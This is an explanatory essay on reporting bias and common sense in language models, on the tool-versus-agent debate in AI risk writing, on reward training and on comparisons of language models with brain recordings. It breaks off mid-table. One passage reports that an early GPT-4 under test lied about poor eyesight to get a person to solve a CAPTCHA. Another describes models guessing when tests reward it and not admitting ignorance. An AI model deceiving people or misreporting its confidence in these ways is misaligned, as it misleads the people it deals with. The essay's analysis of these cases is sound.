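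Ernest Davis wrote most of the schemas, at about three an hour. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned him by email that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. For several years no program came close to solving the schemas. At the only contest, in 2016, six programs tried 60 similar problems, most taken from literature. Most entrants used hand-coded knowledge, and their programs did no better than chance on new examples. The best program, a neural network, scored 58%, and according to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* the organisers awarded no prize.

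### How often people write about breathing

Researchers who tried to extract common sense from text usually assumed that frequent statements were more likely to be true or typical. Gordon and Van Durme checked this assumption in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), using Google's counts of word sequences in about a trillion words of web text.

| Words | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
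| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| exhaled | 168,985 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

A program that judged how common events are by these text counts would conclude that murder is more common than breathing. "Won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. People mentioned their eyes about 390 times as often as their spleens. In the United States in 2006, there were about 1,200 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash, but the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often.

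Gordon and Van Durme called the gap reporting bias. They traced it partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People don't say "I paid for the book and then I owned it". They also write about what interests them, so they mention murder more often than blinking. Some knowledge may never be stated because people are born with it or acquire it before they can talk. One example, which Lenat also used, is that an object can't be in two places at once.

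More text does not obviously help. KNEXT, a program that derives general claims from sentences, extracted 327 times the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 times the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. In an earlier evaluation of its output, claims found twice were better than those found once, but further repetition made little difference.

Gordon and Van Durme wrote that "at worst" reporting bias may set an upper limit on how much human knowledge a program can learn from text.

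### Unstated facts that leave traces

They also suggested that a program might infer what people leave unsaid from how they phrase things. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. "The tree had no branches" is worth saying only because trees usually have them. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that the speaker expected it to break.

In 2012 Gordon and Lenhart Schubert had already tried something similar in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*. They used sentences such as "Bob hasn't slept in two days" to estimate how often people normally do things. Their program searched for complaints about gaps of hours, days, weeks, months and years, and preferred the shorter interval unless a longer one was nearly as common. It therefore ignored most exaggerations, such as not having slept in weeks. Two judges rated 200 of its estimates from 1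 (agree) to 5 (disagree), averaging about 2.5. Answering "daily" for every event scored between 3.1 and 3.5, though on a broader sample.

Gordon and Schubert had to write their patterns by hand, but training pushes a language model to learn such patterns without being given them. Suppose a model must predict the next word after "I dropped the glass, but it didn't". If it has learned that dropped glasses tend to break, it might give "break" a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. If it hasn't, it might give "break" a probability of 1/64, for a loss of 6 bits. Training on such sentences therefore favors learning the usual outcome, even though the sentences say it didn't happen.

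Log loss also rewards a model for copying the distortion. An ideal predictor of web text would give "murdered" a higher probability than "breathed", because people write it more often. The same model could still answer correctly if asked which happens more often, since an answer to that question is a different kind of text from a news report. A model's word probabilities are therefore an uncertain guide to how much common sense it has learned.

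### GPT-2 and the rare event

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated the 2013 comparisons with GPT-2 and with BERT and RoBERTa, two models that learned by filling in hidden words. They used published statistics to estimate how often an American does various things in a lifetime, and compared these estimates with the probabilities the models gave to words after openings such as "The person is".

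The models were closer to reality than raw counts for some common actions, including blinking and eating, but further from it for breathing and thinking. They also exaggerated how often rare events such as dying happen. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, where zero is a perfect match, the raw counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08 and GPT-2 3.77. The difficulty just described also affects these figures, and Shwartz and Choi say that such scores are only a stand-in for plausibility.

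Shwartz and Choi's test of outcomes is fairer because the program must choose between two answers. In one question from COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the program must decide whether she lost her appetite or poured milk into the bowl. The largest GPT-2 got 61% right, compared with 55% for always choosing the more common answer. Shwartz and Choi then tried the 2013 remedy by also scoring sentences about denied expectations, such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite". This usually made the results worse, since the models handled "not" poorly. GPT-2's own continuations ranged from ordinary to sensational. After a man turned on a tap, water gushed out of the sink in one continuation and his blood sprayed everywhere in another.

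Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, which appeared the same year, scored 92% on COPA with worked examples in its prompt. GPT-2's poor score was therefore mostly due to the limits of that model rather than limits on what a model can learn from text.

### How the schemas fell

A language model can answer a Winograd question without special training. The tester replaces "it" with each candidate and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the rest of the sentence. For example, if the model gives "is too large" a probability of 1/50 after "because the trophy" and 1/400 after "because the suitcase" (invented figures), the answer is the trophy, by a margin of 3 bits.

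According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first score above chance on the original Winograd schemas came in 2018 and was 57.1%. By the end of 2019, a version of RoBERTa had reached 90.1% after extra training on WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems that online workers wrote and a program filtered to remove the easy ones. The scores below for the GPT models are those their developers reported.

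| System | Winograd schemas | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 71% | Not reported |
| RoBERTa with extra training, 2019 | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-3, instruction only, 2020 | 88% | 70% |
| GPT-3, with several examples, 2020 | 89% | 78% |
| GPT-4, with several examples, 2023 | Not reported | 87.5% |
| People | About 95% | 94% |

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and the sceptic Gary Marcus, accept that the test failed in its purpose and that Hofstadter had been right. They write that it was a mistake to assume that working out what a pronoun refers to requires common sense and the ability to reason with it. It is suspicious when designers disown a test as soon as machines pass it, but Kocijan and colleagues give specific reasons. About 14% of the original examples could be solved from simple word associations. One asks which house Joe will be moving out of, and a Google search found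 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house". Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that performance dropped significantly under stricter scoring and training conditions.

Elazar's group studied models with extra training on the task, so those results do not carry over directly to GPT-3. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's training text contained 132 of the schemas, but that it scored only slightly lower on the others. The fairest reading is that a text predictor learned to resolve most of these sentences, including many that depend on sizes and motives, and that the sentences cover only a small part of common sense. Levesque's rule against simple co-occurrence excluded sentences that the simple counts of 2011 could resolve, but not those that a model predicting each word from everything before it could resolve.

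### Where models still fell short

Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models on EWoK, the 2024 test of basic world knowledge. The best model scored 80%, while people scored 95%. The average model scored 86% on social interactions, such as whether someone who is polite is showing respect. On spatial relations it scored 62%, 12 points above guessing, while people scored 96%.

This pattern is roughly what reporting bias would predict, since people often write about insults and rarely about whether a piano is to their left or right. The models' scores also changed by up to seven points when the researchers swapped in different names and objects, which should not matter. One small model, phi-1.5, scored higher than people on questions about how objects move. Its developers had trained it largely on text written by other language models, so text that spells out ordinary things may help. But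 that part of the test had only 75 questions, and phi-1, from the same family, was among the worst models overall. All 20 models were smaller than the leading ones at the time, so the results are weak evidence of what text can teach a larger model.

Image captions also leave out the obvious, because the people who write them assume the reader can see the picture. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that a caption is more likely to read "at the game today!" than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". They searched about two billion image captions from the web and estimated that only 0.1% described where things were in relation to each other. The word "black" appeared in 3.2%.

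They then tested 32 versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, trained on between 80 million and two billion pairs. More data and larger models made CLIP much better at recognising objects, but made no clear difference on spatial relations or on "before" and "after", and helped very little on negation. Five sizes of the model chose the right spatial caption between 26% and 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

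CLIP doesn't predict text, though, so this is only indirect evidence about language models. The commercial models in the study do predict text, and they did much better. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5% on spatial relations, and OpenAI's o1 scored 97% on before and after. Negation was still hard for them, and the best score was only 65%. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from data the companies collected on purpose.

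By 2025 the leading models sometimes relied too much on what is normal. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, showed five of them pictures of familiar things. All five correctly counted features such as the stripes of an Adidas logo. When the researchers added a third leg to a bird, the models counted the legs correctly 1% of the time. Across all the altered pictures they averaged 17%, and about three-quarters of their answers would have been right for the usual version. Some of these errors may be failures of vision, but a model that answers "two" for a three-legged bird has learned how many legs birds normally have, which is the kind of fact that reporting bias was expected to keep models from learning.

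### Distorted text, learnable knowledge

The premise of the reporting-bias argument still holds. People write about the world in proportions very different from the real ones, and this bias persists even across billions of captions.

Gordon and Van Durme were right that people leave much common sense unwritten, but the conclusion that a program therefore can't learn it from text was mostly wrong. GPT-3 learned enough from text alone to answer nine in ten questions about ordinary causes and pronouns. Gordon and Van Durme had offered this conclusion only as the worst case, so they deserve little blame for it. They already had counts from more text than GPT-3 read, so a shortage of text was not the problem. Their suggestion of learning everyday actions from video looks sensible, given how slowly models learned spatial knowledge from text. They were also right that unstated facts leave traces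 in what people presuppose and deny, although they expected programs to find those traces by looking for particular constructions.

Lenat was right that narrow systems failed for lack of broad everyday knowledge, but others thought so too. In 1983 John McCarthy had called extending the understanding of common sense the key problem facing AI. Lenat's distinctive claim was that people would have to enter a large base of knowledge before a machine could learn much by itself, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 refute that. Cyc, his hand-coded knowledge base, grew far more slowly than text collections did. According to a column in Cognitive World, it contains 15 million items, mostly general rules such as "If you own something, you own all its parts". Entering facts by hand did not avoid reporting bias either. Lenat recalled that Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its only entries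 for people from earlier times were for famous people.

Lenat's remark that the more we know, the more we can learn has held up better. In-context learning also depends on a large base of knowledge, though GPT-3 acquired its knowledge by predicting text.

Asking people to write down the obvious, a method closer to Lenat's plan, has also proved useful. Kamath and colleagues paid people to caption 100 photographs. With ordinary instructions, 2% of the captions mentioned something that was absent, and 2% said what came before or after. When the instructions asked for such details, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. In a separate trial, they trained a model further on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it only to 50.7%.

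## From predicting text to pursuing goals

A model that has learned common sense from text doesn't use it until someone writes a prompt. Before 2018, most writers on AI risk worried about machines that act and seldom discussed text prediction, but several debated a similar kind of machine, one that only answers questions or makes suggestions. The GPT models, and the agents that developers later built from them, were a test of those arguments.

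### Yudkowsky on neural networks and goals

In 2008 Yudkowsky complained that people kept presenting neural networks as a revolution, when they had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* dates the post to 17 November and summarises its point: logic and neural networks are only two of many designs. Yudkowsky glossed "failing" as "not yet succeeding" and added that the fact supported no particular conclusion, so he ruled out nothing about neural networks, although readers often cite the post as a failed forecast. He did rule out hand-written logic, which he thought would fall short of general intelligence even on a computer as big as the moon.

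His main objection to neural networks was about safety. In a paper from the same year he wrote that "the user has no idea how the neural net is making its decisions", and he feared that researchers would develop powerful methods nobody could make safe. This worry was prescient, since nobody can yet work out a large model's reasons from its parameters.

Yudkowsky also argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to a book by Nick Bostrom, quotes his claim that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it must plan what to learn and pick a good answer out of an enormous number of bad ones. But GPT-3 comes close to being a capable answering machine without goals. OpenAI chose its training text, and a fixed rule adjusted its parameters to lower the log loss. Yudkowsky was right that good answers need a strong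 process of selection, but GPT-3's selection happened during training, and the model did not have to plan any of it.

### Karnofsky's tool and Bostrom's oracle

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's organisation for assuming that an advanced AI would be an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He argued that a tool and an agent both start by calculating the action that would best serve some aim. The tool then shows a person the result, while the agent carries the action out. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, so he thought that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". He saw no reason to expect such a system to trick anyone.

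Karnofsky also addressed the objection that rivals would race to build agents. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution out of short-sighted greed, and that the remedy was security against such people.

Yudkowsky answered later that year that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People also can't check advice they don't understand, such as a proposed DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the user's most powerful resource is the AI itself, so a tool that accurately reports the best plan it finds may recommend turning itself into an agent.

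Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorted AIs into four "castes". Oracles answer questions, genies carry out one command and wait for the next, sovereigns pursue long-range aims unattended, and tools are not built to pursue goals. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom held that each caste could more or less imitate the others, so they differed in how people might control them, not in what they could ultimately do. He also thought that anyone able to build a good oracle could probably build a generally capable AI. On that view, limiting an AI to answering questions would not be enough to provide lasting safety.

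### Gwern and Christiano in 2016

Gwern, the pseudonymous writer who later wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gave the fullest reply to Karnofsky in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Its central claim is that "Tool AIs will be inferior to Agent AIs in both actions and intelligence". Gwern has since revised the essay, which now mentions GPT-3, so only that claim can safely be dated to 2016.

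Gwern's argument about actions is economic. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed, so businesses will be tempted to drop the person. The argument about intelligence is that a system that chooses its own data, tries its best idea and builds on the result should learn more than one that makes a best guess from a fixed collection. Gwern's example is AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero. It reached professional level by learning to predict the moves of human Go players, then became superhuman by playing against itself. If Gwern was right, pure predictors could not remain the most capable systems for long.

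In November 2016 Christiano wrote that it was "conceivable that we will build 'prosaic' AGI", meaning AGI that reveals no fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. He pictured a large network that reproduces quick human judgements, combined with memory and attention and trained by some mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. He did not predict that this would happen, but he argued that safety researchers should prepare for it because nobody would know how to align such a system, and building it might not teach them how. In 2017 he and several colleagues, including Amodei and Legg, trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person choose the better of two short clips about 900 times. The method later helped turn GPT-3 into an assistant.

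### Four kinds of training signal

A text predictor already imitates agents in one sense, because stories, emails and chat logs record people pursuing goals. Gwern writes that the idea of an agent hidden inside a tool seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved so good at playing roles. But GPT-3's goals lasted only as long as the text it was continuing. Developers made such goals more dependable in stages.

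| Stage | Input | Training signal | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (GPT-3, 2020) | About 300 billion tokens of text | Log loss on each next token | 76% on the last-word test LAMBADA, up from GPT-2's 63% |
| Instruction tuning (Google's FLAN, 2021) | About 60 existing datasets, rewritten as instructions with answers | Log loss on the answers | Beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tests without worked examples |
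| Human ratings (InstructGPT, 2022) | Prompts, with several outputs that contractors ranked | A score from a network that imitates the rankings | Raters preferred it to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time |
| Checkable answers (DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025) | Problems whose answers a program can check | A reward for a correct answer, and a small one for layout | From 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics contest |

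Instruction tuning is still text prediction, on a narrower kind of text. Ratings change the signal. In InstructGPT, a second network gives each output a score r, and training sets the scores so that the chance of a contractor preferring output A to output B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of one point means a 73% chance, and a gap of two points 88%. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring outputs, but its reward includes a deduction:

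reward = r − β log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_old is the probability that the model gave the output before this stage, p_new is the probability it gives now, and β sets the size of the deduction. The deduction keeps the model close to the earlier predictor even during this stage. Without it, the model would drift toward odd text that the scoring network overrates.

Answers that can be checked don't need ratings. For each problem, DeepSeek's method samples a group of answers, say 16, and marks each one right or wrong. It then subtracts the group's average mark and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. If all 16 are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

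Pre-training matters because a model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds. If a pre-trained model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, 16 attempts contain at least one success about 15% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. A network with random parameters would produce nonsense and never earn a reward. Gwern makes the same point about robots, since random arm movements would probably contain no successful grip.

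The last step from predictor to agent is mostly ordinary programming. A program watches the model's output for commands, runs them, and adds the results to the text the model is continuing. For example, the model writes an instruction to run the tests, the program adds a line reporting that two failed, and the model continues from there. Developers can then reward the whole run if the tests pass at the end. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, and that separation made it easy to turn the kind of tool he described into an agent.

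### One base model, before and after

The figure in the last row of the table isolates the effect of the added training unusually well, because DeepSeek started from its ordinary pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and used no examples of reasoning and no human ratings. The test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. During training, the model's answers grew much longer, and it began to recheck its steps and start over without being shown how.

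The contest took place before DeepSeek finished collecting the base model's training text, which may therefore include some of the questions, and that could inflate both scores. DeepSeek also reported that the later training for R1, the finished model, cost about $294,000, compared with nearly $6 million for the base model's final pre-training run. Reward training may have produced such a large gain for about a twentieth of the money because it drew out an ability the base model already had, or because it is a remarkably efficient way to create new ability.

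### Experiments on what reward adds

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, tried to separate these readings by giving the base model more attempts at each question. They compared a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters with a version of it that had gone through reward training. With one attempt per question, the trained version scored much higher. With up to 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME questions, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On this evidence, reward training made good answers more frequent but added no new ones and removed a few.

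The test can count lucky guesses as solutions. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 tries 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest questions and found sound solutions, which reduces this concern, but the number of solved questions still overstates the base model's ability.

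A team led from the University of Washington went further and rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. This is weaker support for the drawing-out reading than it appears, because the training seems to have drawn out memorized problems. Other researchers found that Qwen models could complete more than half of the test's problems when given the first 60% of the text, so the models had evidently seen them before. On new problems, only correct rewards helped. Random rewards also did little for models from other families.

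There is also evidence that reward training can add abilities a model did not gain from prediction. Nvidia researchers trained a small model with rewards for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks, and it solved some logic puzzles that its base model failed on every attempt. For the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind trained one network to predict expert moves and another purely with rewards from self-play. The first was better at predicting expert moves, but the second beat it within a day and found moves that no human data contained.

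A rough calculation helps to reconcile these results. Suppose a correct solution is 500 tokens long. A program choosing tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would produce it with a probability of about 1 in 2^7,800. If the pre-trained model solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has closed nearly all of that gap, and raising the rate to one in two takes only about nine more doublings. There are many correct solutions, so 7,800 is too high, but even after a large correction, pre-training would account for most of the improvement. However, a user can't benefit from one right answer among 1,000 without knowing which it is, so the last nine doublings provide nearly all the practical value.

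Each reading is therefore only partly right. In mathematics and code in 2025, most of the gain from training with reward probably came from making the model succeed often where it had succeeded rarely. When that training runs longer and the model can learn from its own new successes, it can take the model beyond anything its base model would produce in practice.

### Sutskever, Sutton and LeCun

Prominent researchers disagree mainly about what comes next. Sutskever, who in 2011 had speculated that brute force might be enough, said in a December 2024 talk that "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power was still growing and the supply of internet text was not. In a November 2025 interview he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to another age of research. He compared reward-trained models to a student who practises 10,000 hours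 for programming contests and wins them, but has less general skill than a talented student who practised for 100. The comparison fits the experiments above fairly well, since the gains are largest on problems like the ones in training.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview that text prediction is the wrong place to start. He said that predicting text is not a real goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world, and that a mind should learn continually from the results of its own actions. AlphaGo Zero supports his view, but language models so far do not, because their reward training began with models already trained to predict text. Go can be learned without human data because the rules alone determine who won, and a beginner playing another beginner wins half the time, which gives it feedback from the start. A model that begins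 by producing random tokens has no comparable way to work up to a proof written in English.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known forecast of how much each kind of learning would contribute to intelligence. In a 2016 talk he compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning (which includes learning to predict) as the bulk of it, learning from labelled examples as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry. *The Scaling Hypothesis* used the same image in 2020 to say that, with GPT-3, the cake layers were finally rising. DeepSeek's costs fit LeCun's proportions. Grok 4 does not, since its developer, xAI, said in 2025 that it had used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

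LeCun gives text prediction little credit. He wants predictors that learn from video and other sensory data, and has argued for years that errors must accumulate in models that write one token after another. If each token has a chance e of leading the answer astray, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. For e = 0.001 and 5,000 tokens, that is under 1%. This argument assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, which must be false, because reasoning models often get answers of this length right. In January 2025 he predicted that better designs would replace the current kind of language model within three to five years, and it is too early to judge that forecast.

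### What the combination can do and what it has not fixed

The clearest example of the two methods working together is in mathematics. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, writing their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Both were language models trained with heavy reinforcement learning, and both used a great deal of computation on each problem. A separate evaluation of publicly available models found that the best scored only 13 points. Progress in software has been similar, and agents now often finish day-long jobs.

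Made-up facts have proved harder to remove. In September 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, traced the problem to both stages of training. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern that would let a model work them out. Kalai and colleagues proved that if a fifth of such facts appear only once in the training text, a well-calibrated pre-trained model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong when asked. Tests then make the problem worse by rewarding guesses. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, guessing always gives a better expected score than "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost t / (1 − t) points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model's confidence was above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer would lose three points.

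OpenAI published figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5 thinking mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Share of the questions it didn't get right on which it guessed | 99% | 33% |

The two models know about the same amount but differ greatly in whether they admit ignorance, so whether a model guesses depends largely on what post-training rewards. Pre-training can even help. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pre-trained GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well, as log loss encourages, and that post-training weakened the match. But a third is still a high rate of guessing, and changing the rewards cannot supply facts the model never learned.

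### Scoring the writers

| Claim | Direction | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008, on neural networks | No claim was made | Right that people could not inspect them |
| Yudkowsky, on answering machines needing goals | Wrong for GPT-3 | Partly right, since selection took place in training |
| Karnofsky, 2012 | Right until about 2023, wrong since | Mostly wrong |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Right that an oracle could become an agent | No claim about prediction |
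| Gwern, 2016 | Right | Right about prediction followed by reward |
| Christiano, 2016 | Right so far, but he claimed only a possibility | Right |

Karnofsky's record is the most debatable. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a discussion from 2023, one reader credited him with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought that Gwern was winning because developers were adding agency as fast as they could. That seems right. For three years, the most general AI in the world did wait for a question and display an answer. But it didn't work internally as Karnofsky had described, because a language model doesn't list possible actions and score them against an aim.

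He was also too confident about trickery. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes how an OpenAI model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. OpenAI reported that the model, an early version of GPT-4, told the person it had poor eyesight. The testers had given the model a goal, so it was running as an agent, but the predictor already had the skill at deception.

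Yudkowsky's side also made a mistake. In 2017 Soares used the example of filling a cauldron to argue that it would be hard to give a machine any everyday goal without disaster. Another reader in the 2023 discussion pointed out that ChatGPT interprets most requests as people intend, and a third attributed this to training by imitation. Nobody in the older debate had suggested that learning to predict human writing would also teach a machine what people mean by their instructions. Understanding instructions is weak evidence of whether a machine will keep to them under strong reward.

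Gwern deserves the most credit for a claim that ruled something out, with one qualification. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern expected in 2022 that general-purpose agents might arrive suddenly, through a successor to DeepMind's Gato. According to a later note in the essay, Google dropped that work after ChatGPT to concentrate on a rival language model. Today's agents grew out of text predictors, which is closer to what Christiano had described. But Christiano called this only "conceivable", and he deserves credit mainly for telling people to prepare.

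## Next-word prediction and the human brain

Before 2018, some writers on prediction were thinking about brains more than machines. A popular theory in neuroscience held that the brain itself works by predicting. If so, text predictors would share something basic with the one system everyone agrees is intelligent. GPT-2 let neuroscientists test this for language by comparing a trained predictor with recordings of people's brains. The early results seemed to support the theory strongly, but later analyses have weakened much of that support.

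### The brain as a prediction machine

The theory, which neuroscientists call predictive coding, took its modern form in work on vision. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard described a model of the visual cortex in which higher areas continually predict the activity of lower ones. As *Language Processing as Cue Integration* explains, feedback connections carry the predictions down, and forward connections carry up only the difference between prediction and input. After Rao and Ballard trained the model on photographs of natural scenes, some of its units responded strongly to a short bar but weakly to a long one, as some real cells do. Lines in natural scenes usually continue, so the higher level could predict most of a long bar, leaving little error to pass on.

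The neuroscientist Karl Friston extended the idea to the whole brain, and to action as well as perception. In Friston's theory, the brain keeps a quantity called free energy as low as it can:

F = −log p(o) + D

Here o is the sensory input, and p(o) is the probability the brain's model of the world assigns to it. D, which is never negative, measures how far the brain's guess about the causes of the input is from the best guess its model allows. The first term is log loss, applied to sensations instead of words. The brain can lower F by revising its guess, improving its model, or acting to change the input. For example, someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can put on a coat.

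Critics asked why animals don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there if their brains try to minimise surprise. Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, with a colleague, replied in 2012 that animals don't expect to live in dark rooms, so staying in one would be surprising. That answers the objection, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because one can explain almost any behaviour by assuming the right expectations.

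Clark's 2013 article "Whatever next?" brings this work together and opens by proposing that brains are "essentially prediction machines". Jeff Hawkins, the engineer behind the PalmPilot handheld computer, had made the boldest version of the claim in the 2004 book *On Intelligence*. Hawkins called prediction the main function of the cortex and the foundation of intelligence, and wanted to build machines that worked the same way. None of these writers proposed a machine that would learn by predicting text.

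Other researchers have applied the theory to language. *A neuro-cognitive model of comprehension based on prediction and unification* proposes that the brain uses meaning to predict words and sounds, and compares its predictions with the input at each level. *Brain-AI convergence*, a 2026 review, still describes language processing in the cortex this way.

### Reading effort and improbable words

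John Hale in 2001 and Roger Levy in 2008 made the much narrower claim that less probable words take more effort to process. They measured improbability by surprisal, the log loss on a word given the words before it. Levy showed that surprisal also equals the amount by which the word changes a reader's beliefs about the sentence. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, but most readers first take it for a noun. Suppose a reader gives the verb reading a probability of 1/16, and the next word, "the", is certain on that reading and impossible on the other. Then "the" has a probability of 1/16 and a surprisal of 4 bits. Seeing it raises the reader's probability for the verb reading from 1/16 to 1, which is also a change of 4 bits.

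Hale and Levy could be right even if the brain does not work mainly by prediction. An improbable word may take longer to process because the brain had predicted a different one, or because the word is harder to fit into the sentence once it arrives.

There is solid evidence that people process predictable words more easily. Researchers reported in 2003 that people read a word faster when it often follows the word before it. Surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is in context, also reliably predicts the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word, according to *Linguistics and human brain*. For some years, surprisals from better language models matched reading times more closely.

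That trend then reversed. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared 17 models from three families, including GPT-2, with the reading times of 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. In each family the smallest model fitted the reading times best, although the larger ones predicted text better. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) attributed this mainly to the amount of training data. Most models fitted best after about two billion tokens of training and worse after that. Two billion tokens is roughly 1.3 billion words, at least three times what Xie and Alanwar estimate that a person takes in by the age of 20.

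Oh and Linzen (2025) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that large language models have memorized too many facts and retain too much of the preceding text to predict words as people do. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model easily predicts "Tupelo", but many readers don't know where Presley was born. A transformer can also use a name from thousands of words earlier that a reader has forgotten.

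Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a simpler explanation. In eye-movement data from 470 people reading 55 passages, a word's frequency, or its probability given only the previous word, matched reading times better than counts of longer sequences did. The transformers they tested matched reading times best at the point in training when their predictions most resembled these simple counts. People usually spend less than a quarter of a second on a word, so their eyes must often move on before the brain has made full sense of the sentence. If this explanation is right, reading times would be a poor test of *Brain-AI convergence* and similar accounts, which are about comprehension. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of reading in Chinese, suggests that the relation may also depend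 on the type of text.

This evidence undermines the idea that a machine becomes more like a human reader as it gets better at prediction, but it doesn't refute Hale and Levy, whose claim concerns the reader's own probabilities. Sentences like "The old man the boat" are a bigger problem for surprisal theory itself. People often have severe trouble with them, but language models' surprisals imply only mild trouble. Oh and Linzen suggest that a model can consider both readings at once, which a person can't easily do. The other possibility is that going back to reinterpret a sentence takes effort that surprisal doesn't measure.

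### How researchers make a brain score

A brain score measures how well a model's internal activity predicts a person's brain activity for the same words.

1. Record people's brains while they read or listen. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen every couple of seconds in thousands of small blocks of tissue, or voxels. Electrodes that surgeons place on the brains of some epilepsy patients respond within milliseconds.
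2. Run the same words through a language model and save its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. Each of the 48 layers in the largest GPT-2 produces 1,600 of them per token.
3. Using most of the text, find the weighted sum of these 1,600 numbers that comes closest to the activity of each voxel or electrode.
4. Use the same weights to predict brain activity for the rest of the text, and correlate the predictions with the recordings. Divide by a ceiling, which is an estimate of the best correlation possible given the noise in the data.

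The fourth step has to use new text. One widely used experiment has only 384 sentences, so a sum with 1,600 adjustable weights could match all of them by accident.

In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) scored 43 models against three sets of brain recordings. The largest GPT-2 did best overall. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammar, showed no such relation. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is "optimized for predictive processing".

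| Recordings | Ceiling | GPT-2's score, as a share of the ceiling | Implied correlation | Share of all variation in the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
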